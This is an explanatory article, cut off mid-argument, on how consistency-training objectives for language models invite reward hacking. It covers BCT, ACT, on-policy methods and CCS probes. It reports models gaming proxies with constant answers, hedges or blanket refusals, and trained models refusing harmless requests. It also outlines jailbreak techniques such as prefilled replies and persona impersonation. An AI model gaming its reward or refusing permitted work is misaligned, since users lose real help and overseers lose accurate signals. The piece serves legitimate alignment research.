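# Reward hacking when models are trained for consistency instead of correctness

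## What a consistency objective measures and what it leaves out

Consistency training methods adjust a language model so that its answers agree with one another or with a chosen reference response. The consistency objective scores this agreement, not whether the answers are correct, so a model can score perfectly and still be useless. The appeal of these methods is mostly practical. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) notes that they scale well and need few or no labels. Correct answers are expensive to collect, and many requests have no single correct answer, but comparing two answers from the same model is easy.

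### Training on a reward

A language model first learns to predict text, and post-training then turns it into an assistant. Much of post-training is preference training, in which people or other models judge which of two responses is better and the model learns to produce the preferred kind. In the classic method described in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), developers train a model to follow instructions, fit a reward model (a second network that scores responses) to people's preferences, and then optimise the first model against those scores. Some methods skip the reward model and train directly on the preference pairs. Lambert calls the reward "at best a proxy objective", which is why optimising it too hard causes problems.

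The optimising step is usually reinforcement learning, which samples responses from the model, scores them and makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The scores can also come from a judge, a language model that scores responses against written criteria. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), the judge either checks each criterion separately, with a formula combining the results, or considers all the criteria together and gives one overall score. With the first method, a response that meets criteria carrying 80% of the total weight scores 0.8.

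A common algorithm for this is GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For each question, it samples a group of responses, scores them, subtracts the group's average score from each and divides by the group's standard deviation. If six of eight responses score 1 and two score 0, the average is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each of the six gets a push of +0.58 and each of the two gets −1.73. Because only score differences within the group matter, every push is zero when all eight responses get the same score. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) points out that the model then learns nothing from that question, except through a penalty term that limits drift from an earlier copy of the model.

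*Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) defines reward hacking as behaviour that diverges from the intended objective as a result of optimising a proxy reward. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) attributes it to Goodhart's law, the principle that an imperfect measure becomes unreliable when it is strongly optimised.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small open model on medical and science questions with a judge supplying the reward, then had a panel of three stronger models score the same responses against the same criteria. With a weak judge, the training reward kept rising while the panel's score levelled off. In medicine, the share of the judge's newly credited criteria (those it had not credited at the previous checkpoint) that all three panel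 members rejected rose from 39% to 65% over training. With a strong judge, that share stayed between 15% and 21%. Because the panel members are also models, these figures measure disagreement with better judges rather than error. Still, on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the model trained with the weak judge peaked partway through training and then lost a quarter of its gain.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) considers the case where an automatic checker accepts or rejects each response, and defines the training objective as the probability of acceptance. Correctness does not appear in the objective, so an accepted wrong answer counts as much as an accepted right one. Such a checker is at least meant to test correctness, though it sometimes makes mistakes, whereas a consistency objective is not meant to test correctness at all.

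### The general loss

Africa and Mani write the objective as a loss, a quantity that training pushes down:

L = E[ d( f(x, t1), f(x, t2) ) ]

Here x is a prompt, and t1 and t2 are two ways of presenting it to the model or sampling a response. They might be two wordings, two answer formats or two random samples. The function f selects what to compare, such as the final answer, the full text or the model's internal activations. The distance d is zero when the two outputs match and grows the more they differ. E is the average over prompts and pairs.

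The choice of f and d determines which differences between outputs count. If f keeps only the final "yes" or "no", a well-reasoned "yes" and a groundless one have distance zero. If d compares meaning, so do two differently worded refusals. No choice of f and d makes the objective depend on the true answer, because the formula doesn't include it. Older machine-learning theory also separates consistency from correctness. *Active Learning from Weak and Strong Labelers* (2015) defines a classifier's error as the probability that its output differs from the label, and the disagreement between two classifiers as the probability that their outputs differ from each other. Computing the disagreement requires only unlabelled data.

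In *It's Time to Optimize for Self-Consistency*, Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) argue for objectives of this type but formulate them slightly differently, as a rule linking inputs to outputs. When two prompts are related in a given way, the responses must be related in a matching way; the score is 0 if they are and −1 if they aren't. The simplest case is invariance, f(g(x)) = f(x), where g is a change to the prompt that should make no difference. In their example, one user asks for confirmation that the flavouring MSG is safe, and another asks for confirmation that it is harmful. A model that says yes to both is sycophantic because it shifts its answer toward what the user seems to believe. The rule can also require responses to differ, for instance by giving opposite verdicts on two statements that contradict each other.

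In practice developers aim at one of three targets.

One kind of consistency objective requires the model to give the same answer to two wordings of a question. Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) fine-tunes a model to respond to a prompt containing a misleading cue as it did to the same prompt without the cue. Activation consistency training (ACT) has the same aim but matches the model's internal activations instead of its responses.

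With repeated samples, the prompt stays fixed and only the random draw changes. The usual reward is based on a majority vote. Each sampled answer gets 1 if it matches the most common answer in its group and 0 otherwise. If seven of eight samples give the same wrong answer and the eighth is correct, the seven get 1 and the eighth gets 0.

When the objective uses a reference, the reference stays fixed and training moves the model toward it. The reference can be written by a human or generated by a model. *Compute as Teacher* (2025) rewards responses against a pseudo-reference that a model produces. For open-ended tasks, a model turns the pseudo-reference into at least five yes/no criteria, and a judge scores each response by the share of criteria it meets. BCT combines two of these targets. It trains for invariance to a cue by using the model's own clean-prompt response as the reference, so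 any errors in that response become part of the training target.

### One question, two wordings

Suppose a model answers a thousand factual yes/no questions, half of which have the true answer "yes", and each question is worded in two ways that don't change the true answer. If the model is right 90% of the time, independently on each wording, it is right on both with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and wrong on both with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. Two wrong answers to a yes/no question are always the same, so the model's two answers match 82% of the time.

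| Behaviour | Agreement | Accuracy | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right 90% of the time, independently on each wording | 82% | 90% | High, with some contradictions |
| Right on both wordings of 90% of questions, wrong on both for the rest | 100% | 90% | High, with repeatable errors |
| Tosses a coin on each wording | 50% | 50% | None |
| Always says "yes" | 100% | 50% | None |
| Always refuses | 100% | 0% (no answers) | None |
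| Always gives the same wrong answer | 100% | 0% | Worse than none |

When the reward is agreement alone, the useful model with independent errors scores lower than every constant policy in the table. Switching from this model to one that always answers "yes" lowers accuracy by 40 points and raises reward by 18 points. The last three rows are degenerate solutions, which are policies that score at or near the maximum while doing none of the task. Pres and colleagues accept that such policies can satisfy a consistency metric.

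If errors are independent, a model with accuracy p agrees with itself with probability p² + (1 − p)². This value is the same for p and 1 − p, so a model that is right 10% of the time gets the same consistency score, 82%, as one that is right 90% of the time.

Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, correct agreement for chance by subtracting the rate expected from guessing and rescaling, so that guessing scores 0 and perfect agreement scores 1. On a binary test the guessing rate is one half, so 82% agreement becomes (0.82 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.64. This helps compare tests with different numbers of options, but a model that always says "yes" still scores 1.

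Pairing each question with its negation works better against a model that always says "yes", because "yes" to "Is MSG safe?" contradicts "yes" to "Is MSG harmful?" It doesn't catch a model that is reliably wrong, which answers "no" to the first and "yes" to the second without contradicting itself. Refusals don't contradict each other either. If the scorer counts two refusals as a match, they earn full credit, and if it drops refused pairs from the average, refusing carries no penalty.

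### What disagreement does reveal

Consistency still gives some information about correctness. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) observe in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* that when two outputs break a logical rule, at least one must be wrong, even if nobody can tell which. If a model gives binary answers to two wordings of the same question, its average error rate across the two wordings must therefore be at least half the rate at which its answers disagree.

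Let D be the share of pairs on which the two answers differ, and B the share on which both are wrong. When the answers differ, exactly one is wrong, so a differing pair contributes one error in two answers. A pair that is wrong on both wordings contributes two in two. The average error rate is therefore

error = D/2 + B

and since B lies somewhere between 0 and 1 − D, the error lies between D/2 and 1 − D/2. With 20% disagreement it can be anything from 10% to 90%. With no disagreement at all it can be anything from 0% to 100%. In the worked example D is 0.18 and B is 0.01, which gives back the error rate of 10%.

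Disagreement therefore sets a minimum error rate, because each differing pair contains one wrong answer. Training the pair to agree removes that minimum but not necessarily the errors, since the pair can end up with either no wrong answers or two. If a fraction r of the differing pairs end up agreeing on the right answer and nothing else changes, the error rate changes by D × (1/2 − r). Accuracy improves if more than half of these pairs end up right and gets worse if fewer than half do. Much of the dispute over consistency training is about the value of r in practice.

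(With more than two possible answers the floor survives but the ceiling does not, since two answers can differ and both be wrong.)

Consistency checks are useful as a test because they put a lower bound on a model's error. Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that plays far above human level, so no person could grade its evaluations directly. They took 200,000 positions without pawns, where rotating or mirroring the board cannot affect the outcome, and compared the engine's evaluations before and after. On a scale from −1 to 1, the evaluations differed by more than 0.25 in 0.6% of positions and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. If two evaluations differ by 0.5, at least one is off by 0.25 or more, which a beginner can verify without knowing who is winning.

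The problem is B, the errors that repeat. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) counted an error as self-consistent when a model's default answer and fifteen further random samples all meant the same wrong thing. Across nine Qwen and Llama models, from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors on trivia and science questions, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about level or rose slightly. A larger share of a bigger model's mistakes are therefore ones that agreement cannot expose. On science questions answered by an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, a detector based on how much the meaning varies between samples scored 0.88 at telling right answers from inconsistent errors, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, but only 0.46 at telling them from self-consistent errors.

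Self-consistent errors tend to be model-specific. A larger Llama model consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where one Qwen model made a self-consistent error. Comparing answers from different models can therefore catch mistakes that comparing a model's answers with each other misses.

Mancoridis and Hitzig asked ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, to produce something with a stated property, then asked each model whether its own output had that property. In one test, the model rewrites a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" becomes the right option, then answers it. The more self-consistent models also reproduced more of a set of clinical mistakes that physicians had validated, even after the researchers controlled for benchmark performance. This correlation across ten models doesn't show what would happen if a single model were trained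 to be more consistent, but it is evidence against using self-consistency as a stand-in for reliability when choosing between models.

### Proper caution and the test for a shortcut

The refusing model in the table is useless because every one of the thousand questions has an answer. Some real requests, however, ask for help with serious harm or leave out information needed to answer them. A model that declines both wordings of such a request is consistent and also right. Hedging can also be right, since "probably, but the evidence is mixed" is a good answer when the evidence is mixed. Refusal and hedging are shortcuts only where the model could and should have given a proper answer, and a shortcut may have the same wording as an appropriate refusal or hedge.

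Pres and colleagues describe a calibration check that can distinguish accurate statements of uncertainty from hedging. It compares the model's stated probability of answering a question correctly with the share of many sampled answers that are right. A model that reports 60% confidence is well calibrated if it gets those questions right 60% of the time, but is hedging if it gets them right 95% of the time. In either case, it can get a perfect consistency score by repeating "60%" for every rewording. Pres and colleagues note that this check, unlike their other examples, needs a source of truth outside the model. Agreement between samples is no substitute, because a model that gives the same wrong answer in all sixteen samples would count as certain.

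The test for a shortcut is whether consistency rises over training while accuracy, or substance, falls on answerable requests. Substance applies to open-ended requests, which may have no single right answer, but where a reader can still judge whether the response commits to something and supplies what was asked for. A rise in refusals is not enough by itself, since the new refusals may be deserved. A fall in accuracy without a gain in consistency is not enough either, since it is more likely ordinary damage from further training. If consistency rises and accuracy stays flat, the model has become more predictable but not more correct, which may or may not be worth having but is not a shortcut in this sense.

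For this test, accuracy has to be measured over all the questions, not only the ones the model answers. Suppose a model answers all of 100 answerable questions and gets 80 right, and after training it answers only 50 and gets 48 right. Its accuracy on the questions it answers has risen from 80% to 96%, but its accuracy over all 100 has fallen from 80% to 48%. The measure of accuracy or substance also has to come from outside the training signal, from known answers or an independent judge. Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment shows why, since the weak judge's own scores kept rising throughout. Results broken down by type of request are also more informative than a single total, because an average can hide a shortcut that appears only on one kind of question, such as contested political ones, if the model improves elsewhere.

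## The case for training on consistency

Advocates of consistency training start from failures that a single response can't reveal, such as the sycophancy in the MSG example, where each reply may look reasonable on its own. Pres and colleagues argue that sycophancy, contradictions between related facts and confident errors persist because standard training scores each response separately. Neither reinforcement learning nor supervised fine-tuning, which makes a given response to a given prompt more likely, compares the answers to related prompts. A model trained on enough good examples might become consistent anyway, but Pres and colleagues think developers have nearly used up the text they can easily obtain, and the failures remain.

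Pres and colleagues also argue that consistency is easier to specify. To correct sycophancy one response at a time, someone has to supply or grade the right answer to every question. A rule that compares pairs of responses needs only the judgement that a user's opinion shouldn't change the answer to a factual question. They say checking whether two responses agree is much easier than writing a good one, so current models can do the checking at scale. The training also doesn't have to teach new behaviour, since the model already gives the good answer to some wordings of a question. The argument is most convincing for short factual answers, because long ones are harder to compare. Pres and colleagues accept that if the judge of consistency learned from human feedback, the training will have the usual problems of such feedback, including reward hacking.

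A consistency rule applies only to pairs of prompts whose difference shouldn't matter, so a developer can require a model to give every user the same facts and still let its advice follow the values that users have stated.

### Consistency as a constraint or an added term

Pres and colleagues write the rule as a function φ(x1, y1, x2, y2) of two prompts and the responses to them. Under their 0 or −1 scoring, the average of φ is minus the share of pairs that break the rule. They combine φ with L, an ordinary training objective such as the likelihood of good responses or closeness to an earlier copy of the model:

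- as a constraint: maximise L, subject to E[φ] = 0
- as a regulariser: maximise L + λE[φ], where λ sets how much consistency counts

The constraint generally provides no gradient for training, so developers have to enforce it when the model generates text, for instance by discarding responses that violate it. Developers can use the regulariser as a reward in reinforcement learning. A common alternative is to sample many responses and fine-tune the model on the consistent ones.

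Suppose L is plain accuracy on the thousand yes/no questions from the previous section. The model that is right 90% of the time, independently on each wording, disagrees with itself on 18% of pairs and scores 0.90 − 0.18λ. The model that always answers "yes" scores 0.50 at every λ, so it scores higher than the first model once λ exceeds about 2.2. But a model that gives matching answers to both wordings and is right on 90% of questions scores 0.90 at every λ. With a good L in the objective, the constant answer is therefore never the best policy available, though training might still converge to it if λ is large and the better policy is hard to reach.

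Pres and colleagues concede this risk, writing that a model may converge to "overly conservative behaviors that trivially avoid contradiction". They propose two safeguards, both of which amount to a choice of L. A developer can train for consistency jointly with standard objectives that reward helpfulness and specificity, or can add consistency training at the end with a penalty for drifting too far from the earlier model. Their position paper doesn't test either safeguard. They also don't settle when consistency makes a model more robust and when it makes it rigid.

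### How BCT and ACT work

Chua and colleagues introduced BCT in 2024 to reduce biased reasoning. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, applied it to larger models and added ACT. Their version of BCT has four steps:

1. Take a clean prompt, such as a multiple-choice question.
2. Sample a response to it from the model as it stands before training.
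3. Add a cue to the prompt, such as "I like answer A, but what do you think?", where A is wrong.
4. Fine-tune the model for one pass through the data to produce the saved response when it gets the cued prompt.

The last step is ordinary supervised fine-tuning, with no reward model and no reinforcement learning.

ACT grew out of an experiment with activation patching, which copies a model's internal activations from one run into another. Irpan and colleagues ran Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, on a clean question and recorded its residual stream, the running set of numbers that each layer reads and adds to. They then overwrote the model's activations with the recorded ones as it processed the cued version. The patched model avoided the user's wrong answer 86% of the time, compared with 49% without patching. Patching a single layer raised the rate to only 65%.

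ACT trains the model to produce those clean activations by itself. Its loss is

average over t and l of ‖h(cued prompt, current weights) − h(clean prompt, initial weights)‖²

where h is the residual stream at word-piece t and layer l. The clean activations are a fixed target, so training can't reduce the loss by changing them. Matching every position made the model's behaviour diverge, so Irpan and colleagues matched only the stretch of text at the end that both prompts share. ACT never trains on a response at all.

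### Results on sycophancy

Irpan and colleagues tested four open Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash, a commercial model, with its extended reasoning turned off. The training questions came from three collections of science and reasoning problems. They tested the models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, once with a user suggesting a wrong answer and once unmodified. The table gives the percentage of questions on which the model avoided the wrong answer when a user suggested one, and its accuracy on the unmodified exam.

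| Model | Avoids cue: before | BCT | ACT | MMLU: before | BCT | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 | 61.7 | 64.0 | 61.0 | 61.6 | 58.6 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 | 80.0 | 82.4 | 76.9 | 78.7 | 77.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 | 74.0 | 73.3 | 65.9 | 66.0 | 66.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 | 79.5 | 80.1 | 81.4 | 82.3 | 83.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 | 89.2 | 86.7 | 90.3 | 89.1 | 87.8 |

On the Gemma models, resistance to the cue rose by 10 to 15 points and accuracy mostly held or improved slightly, except with ACT on the smallest model. This improvement is not a shortcut by the test in the previous section. The case is weaker for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was already hard to sway. BCT raised its resistance by three points and lowered its accuracy by about one, while ACT lowered accuracy by 2.5 points with almost no gain in resistance. Because MMLU is multiple choice, these results give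 little information about hedging in open-ended answers.

Irpan and colleagues also argue that BCT avoids the problems of stale data, because the current model generates the training responses. Developers often reuse old fine-tuning datasets, which can go out of date in two ways. The developer's guidelines may have changed, so the model learns an abandoned policy from the old responses, or an older, weaker model may have written the responses, so copying them makes the new model worse. In the sycophancy experiment, fine-tuning Gemini 2.5 Flash on responses from the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo cut its MMLU accuracy from 90.3% to 66.4%.

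Their other experiment, on jailbreaks, gave mixed evidence. The stale responses came from Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was only one generation older. Training on them gave a weaker defence than BCT but left the model more willing to answer harmless requests. MMLU accuracy was slightly lower with stale data on all three models tested. Fresh data seems to matter most when the stale data comes from a much older model.

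### Jailbreaks and the cost to harmless requests

A jailbreak is wording that gets a model to fulfil a harmful request it would normally refuse, for example by presenting the request as fiction. Here the clean prompt is the plain harmful request and the saved response is a refusal. Irpan and colleagues kept only cases where the model refused the plain request but answered the jailbroken one, which left 830 to 1,330 examples per model. BCT and ACT rely on good behaviour on the clean prompt, so without this filter they could make a model consistently unsafe.

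A model that refused everything would have a jailbreak success rate of zero, so the defence figures mean little without knowing how often the model answers harmless requests. Irpan and colleagues measured this with requests that look harmful but aren't, 86 from XSTest and 105 from WildJailbreak. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Model | Training | Jailbreaks that succeed (ClearHarm) | Harmless answered (XSTest) | Harmless answered (WildJailbreak) |
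|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | None | 71.3 | 74.4 | 93.3 |
| | BCT | 3.5 | 72.1 | 90.5 |
| | ACT | 13.5 | 75.6 | 95.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | None | 76.4 | 93.0 | 97.1 |
| | BCT | 11.0 | 93.0 | 89.4 |
| | ACT | 56.3 | 94.2 | 100.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | None | 67.8 | 89.5 | 98.1 |
| | BCT | 2.9 | 77.9 | 73.1 |
| | ACT | 52.2 | 81.4 | 95.2 |

On Gemma 2 27B, BCT stopped nearly all the jailbreaks while the model answered harmless requests two or three points less often, so blanket refusal can't explain the improvement. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, refusals of harmless WildJailbreak requests rose much more, from about 2% to 27%. The model still distinguished most harmless requests from harmful ones, but part of the improvement in safety probably came from refusing more of everything that looked dangerous.

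The 27% may not be typical. The test requests are deliberately borderline, and few real users write such requests. Irpan and colleagues also chose each final model by a combined score for safety and helpfulness, and other BCT settings lost less helpfulness but gained less safety. They expect that mixing in harmless requests with helpful answers, which is standard practice, would fix the problem, but they left these out to compare the methods in isolation. But they measured only whether the model answered, so a vague or unhelpful answer counts as a success.

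DPO, a preference-training method that works directly on pairs of responses, did worse on this point. Irpan and colleagues used the clean response as the preferred one and the jailbroken response as the rejected one. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, DPO defended about as well as BCT, but the model answered only 63.8% of the WildJailbreak requests. Training the model away from its old response as well as toward the clean one seems to have made it even more cautious.

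ACT blocked far fewer jailbreaks than BCT on the newer models, but it usually reduced helpfulness on harmless requests only slightly. Irpan and colleagues speculate that ACT teaches the model to recognise unsafe prompts with few false alarms but many misses. After BCT, Gemini 2.5 Flash tended to refuse briefly and directly, whereas after ACT it explained more, or played along with a role-play without giving the dangerous information. They suggest that training on exact wording, as BCT does, makes responses less varied.

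### Training on the model's own answers

BCT trains the model to reproduce a finished response, so the model never practises recovering from its own mistakes. In *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026) argue that this encourages the model to memorise surface features of the training examples, and they propose training on what the model currently writes instead.

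The method keeps a frozen copy of the original model. At each step the model in training answers the cued prompt, and the frozen copy computes how likely it would have been to write the same answer to the clean prompt. For each word-piece, the training signal is

δ = log(probability under the model, given the cued prompt) − log(probability under the frozen copy, given the clean prompt)

If a user's hint leads the model to write "C" with probability 0.8, and the frozen copy without the hint gives "C" a probability of only 0.1, then δ = log(0.8/0.1) = log 8, or about 2.1, and training makes "C" less likely. If the two probabilities are equal, δ is zero. The average of δ over the model's own answers is the reverse KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another.

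Han and colleagues compared on-policy training with BCT on three models, using 14,222 training pairs and 2,000 separate test questions, all in MMLU format. The models originally chose the user's wrong answer on an average of 15.4% of cued prompts. BCT reduced this to 11.2% and on-policy training to 8.1%. Some of those choices are mistakes the model would make without a hint. Subtracting the rate at which each model picks the same wrong answer on the clean prompt leaves the effect of the hint, which fell from an average of 9.7 points to 5.5 with BCT and 2.4 with on-policy training. Accuracy on clean prompts barely changed, so this is a real reduction in sycophancy, although the test questions closely resemble the training ones.

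Both methods stopped nearly all of a fixed set of jailbreaks. Han and colleagues then trained a separate attacking model against each defended model and allowed it up to 40 attempts per harmful request. On-policy training kept its defence rate near 99%. BCT did worse, though the paper's figures for it are inconsistent. The abstract gives an average defence rate of 87%, but the detailed results show attacks succeeding on 16.9%, 12.0% and 0% of requests for the three models, which averages to a defence rate of about 90%.

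The larger difference was in how the jailbreak training affected other abilities. The table gives percentage scores on GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science questions), MATH-500 (mathematics problems) and IFEval (following precise instructions).

| Model | Test | Before | BCT | On-policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | GPQA-Diamond | 62.6 | 3.5 | 57.6 |
| | MATH-500 | 90.6 | 6.8 | 88.4 |
| | IFEval | 74.1 | 10.2 | 62.1 |
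| Qwen3-8B | GPQA-Diamond | 57.1 | 16.7 | 37.9 |
| | MATH-500 | 80.8 | 57.4 | 59.2 |
| | IFEval | 84.1 | 76.9 | 76.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | GPQA-Diamond | 40.9 | 39.4 | 43.4 |
| | MATH-500 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 88.6 |
| | IFEval | 84.3 | 45.3 | 68.4 |

None of the trained attacker's attempts succeeded against the BCT version of gpt-oss-20b, but the model was nearly useless. It scored 3.5% on GPQA-Diamond, far below the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions, so it was probably failing to give a usable answer most of the time. Han and colleagues report that it refused far too much.

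On-policy training avoided that collapse, but the losses were still larger than "minimal" in the paper's title suggests. Qwen3-8B lost 19 points on GPQA-Diamond and 22 on MATH-500, and instruction-following fell on all three models. The BCT runs used a learning rate ten times that of the on-policy runs and made between five and nine passes over data from only 100 harmful requests, while Irpan and colleagues made a single pass. Some of the damage in the BCT runs may come from those settings rather than from the source of the training text.

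Han and colleagues also used the method to train models to mention safety facts without a reminder. The frozen copy received a relevant fact in its instructions, such as the choking risk of whole cherry tomatoes for small children, and the model in training received only the user's question. On-policy training beat supervised training on two of three models and matched it on the third. Because the benchmark counts a refusal as a pass, a model could get a perfect score by refusing every question, so Han and colleagues added a companion set of harmless questions. Two models scored as well as before or better on this set. Llama-3.1-8B's score fell from 0.89 to 0.81 out of 1, which Han and colleagues attribute to refusals concentrated on a few facts.

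The method takes more compute than BCT because the model has to write new answers throughout training. It also depends on the frozen copy responding well to the clean prompt. Han and colleagues didn't compare it with DPO or with standard training on human feedback, so their results support choosing it over BCT but not over those methods.

### Matching other internal targets

ACT matches the residual stream, but other parts of the network can serve as the target. In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) tried two, the attention step within each layer, which moves information between positions in the text, and the MLP step, which processes each position separately. Attention consistency training trains the model to attend to the shared text in the same pattern with and without the cue. MLP consistency training matches the intermediate values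 inside the MLP step. On sycophancy, both did substantially better than BCT on held-out cues, averaged over five models.

They did less well when the unwanted influence was harder to separate from legitimate context. In one attack, a prompt lists innocuous biographical facts about a person until the model begins to answer as that person. Gautam and colleagues trained Gemma 3 27B to ignore such facts about Hitler, mixing 200 examples with 200 ordinary instructions, and tested it on 44 figures, some villainous and some benign. BCT and MLP consistency training both eliminated the impersonation. But the model trained to match MLP values also behaved worse with the benign figures. According to an online summary by Gautam and colleagues, it could no longer engage constructively with biographical information about harmless people. BCT didn't have this effect. The two methods would have scored the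 same on a test that counted only impersonations.

Another attack puts words such as "Yes, absolutely" at the start of the model's reply, so that the model continues from them. BCT reduced the effect of this attack to zero. The internal methods compare activations on the prompt, which are the same whether or not the planted words follow, because a language model processes text from left to right. Their losses were therefore close to zero from the beginning, which left them almost nothing to train on, and the attack still worked.

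Gautam and colleagues also studied the distressed replies that Gemma models produce after a user rejects their answers many times in a row. BCT nearly eliminated these replies, while all three internal methods made them more frequent. BCT on jailbreaks also reduced sycophancy, but BCT on the distressed replies made the model worse at refusing jailbreaks. The summary suggests this happened because staying calm and continuing to engage is the right response to repeated rejection but not to a dangerous request.

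### Why a fixed response leaves less room for empty answers

When a reward measures only agreement between answers to two wordings of a question, training can change both answers. A model that starts refusing one wording can restore agreement by refusing the other too. BCT removes this option because its target is the response the model gave to the clean prompt before training, which stays the same even if the model starts refusing that prompt.

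The loss in BCT is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the saved response. If we count only the final letter of a multiple-choice answer, a model that gives the saved letter a probability of 0.9 has a loss of 0.11. A model that almost always refuses, and gives the letter a probability of 0.001, has a loss of 6.9, even though its responses are consistent with each other. Always choosing the same letter also fails, because it matches only about a quarter of the saved answers if these are spread evenly over four options.

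This protection depends on the saved responses being varied and substantive. In the sycophancy data, the saved responses answer thousands of different questions, so no single response fits them all. In the jailbreak data, every saved response is a refusal, so a model that refuses everything fits them almost perfectly. This difference would explain why BCT left accuracy nearly unchanged in Irpan and colleagues' sycophancy experiment but made Gemini 2.5 Flash refuse many more harmless requests after jailbreak training. It also supports their proposal to add harmless requests with helpful answers, because a model that refuses everything would then fit the data poorly. Adding these requests may not be enough for every method, since MLP consistency training used the same ordinary instructions as BCT in the impersonation experiment and still damaged benign behaviour.

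On-policy training also has a fixed reference, and its loss, like that of BCT, is lowest when the model matches the frozen copy exactly. But it penalizes a model less for narrowing to one kind of response. Suppose the frozen copy answers a question directly 70% of the time and hedges 30% of the time. For a model that always hedges, the reverse KL divergence is log(1/0.3), or about 1.2. Under BCT, with saved responses sampled from the same mix, a model that gives direct answers a probability of only 0.001 has a loss about 4.2 higher than one that reproduces the mix. The over-refusal test that Han and colleagues used would not detect a model that always hedges, because it counts only one-sentence refusals as failures.

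## The case against, and why empty answers can score perfectly

The theoretical case against consistency training applies to objectives that compare two answers from the model being trained, without a fixed target like the one BCT uses. No policy can score higher on such an objective than one that ignores its input, because that policy's answers always match.

Constant answers are only a small part of the problem, because the loss is zero for any policy that gives the same answer to every wording of a question. There are 2^1000 ways to assign one answer to each of a thousand yes/no questions, and all of them score perfectly, but only one is entirely correct. This count doesn't show how likely training is to reach each policy, since training usually starts from a model that already gets many questions right. But the loss is the same for all these policies, so if training ends at a good one,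 that is due to the starting point or some other part of the method.

Comparing probabilities instead of sampled answers allows another empty solution. A model that picks "yes" or "no" at random for each wording of a question scores perfectly, because it gives "yes" a probability of 0.5 every time.

### Contrast-Consistent Search

That solution came up in Burns, Ye and colleagues' *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), which introduced Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS). CCS was designed to extract a language model's knowledge, as opposed to what it writes, without using any correct answers. It leaves the language model unchanged and trains a probe, a small classifier that uses the model's internal activations to estimate the probability that a statement is true.

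For the question "Are cats mammals?", CCS forms one statement that ends in "Yes" and one that ends in "No", and records the model's activations on each. It then subtracts the average activation of all the "Yes" statements from each "Yes" statement, and does the same for the "No" statements, so that the probe can't rely on the final word. If p⁺ is the probe's probability for the "Yes" statement and p⁻ its probability for the "No" statement, the loss for one question is the sum of two terms:

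- consistency: [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]²
- confidence: min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The consistency term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. Burns and colleagues noticed that a probe can make this term zero by giving every statement a probability of 0.5, so they added the confidence term, which is small only if at least one of the two probabilities is close to zero. The confidence term wouldn't work by itself either, since a probe could minimize it by giving both statements a probability of zero.

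| Probe's output on every question | Consistency | Confidence | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| p⁺ = 0.5, p⁻ = 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| p⁺ = 0, p⁻ = 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| p⁺ = 0.4, p⁻ = 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| p⁺ = 1, p⁻ = 0 (always "yes") | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A probe that gives every statement the same probability k has a loss of (2k − 1)² + k², which reaches its minimum of 0.20 at k = 0.4. Because this is well above zero, the confidence term rules out that solution, as intended. It doesn't rule out a probe that always answers "yes" by scoring every "Yes" statement high and every "No" statement low. Subtracting each group's average does, because both groups then average to zero and a linear probe can't score them this way.

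With both terms in place, CCS worked fairly well. Burns and colleagues tested it on ten datasets of questions with two possible answers. Its accuracy averaged 71.2% across five models, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after a correction for bias toward one answer, and 83.7% for a probe trained on correct answers. They also tried to mislead the models by starting the prompt with wrongly answered questions. Most models were not misled, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%. Advocates of consistency objectives can fairly cite this result, because CCS trained its probe without labels and still found something related to the truth.

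Swapping "true" and "false" throughout leaves a perfect score unchanged, so the loss doesn't determine which of the probe's two outputs means "yes". In their evaluations, Burns and colleagues chose whichever assignment gave higher accuracy, though they also describe a way to make this choice without labels in principle.

### Features unrelated to truth

Burns and colleagues reasoned that truth satisfies rules, such as the negation rule, that few other features inside a language model are likely to satisfy. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proved that a great many features can satisfy the negation rule.

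The proof takes two lines. Let h be any rule that assigns 0 or 1 to each question, for instance 1 if the question mentions an animal. Build a probe with p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. Then

- consistency = [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = 0
- confidence = min(h, 1 − h)² = 0, because either h or 1 − h is zero

The probe has the lowest possible loss and reports only whether the question mentions an animal.

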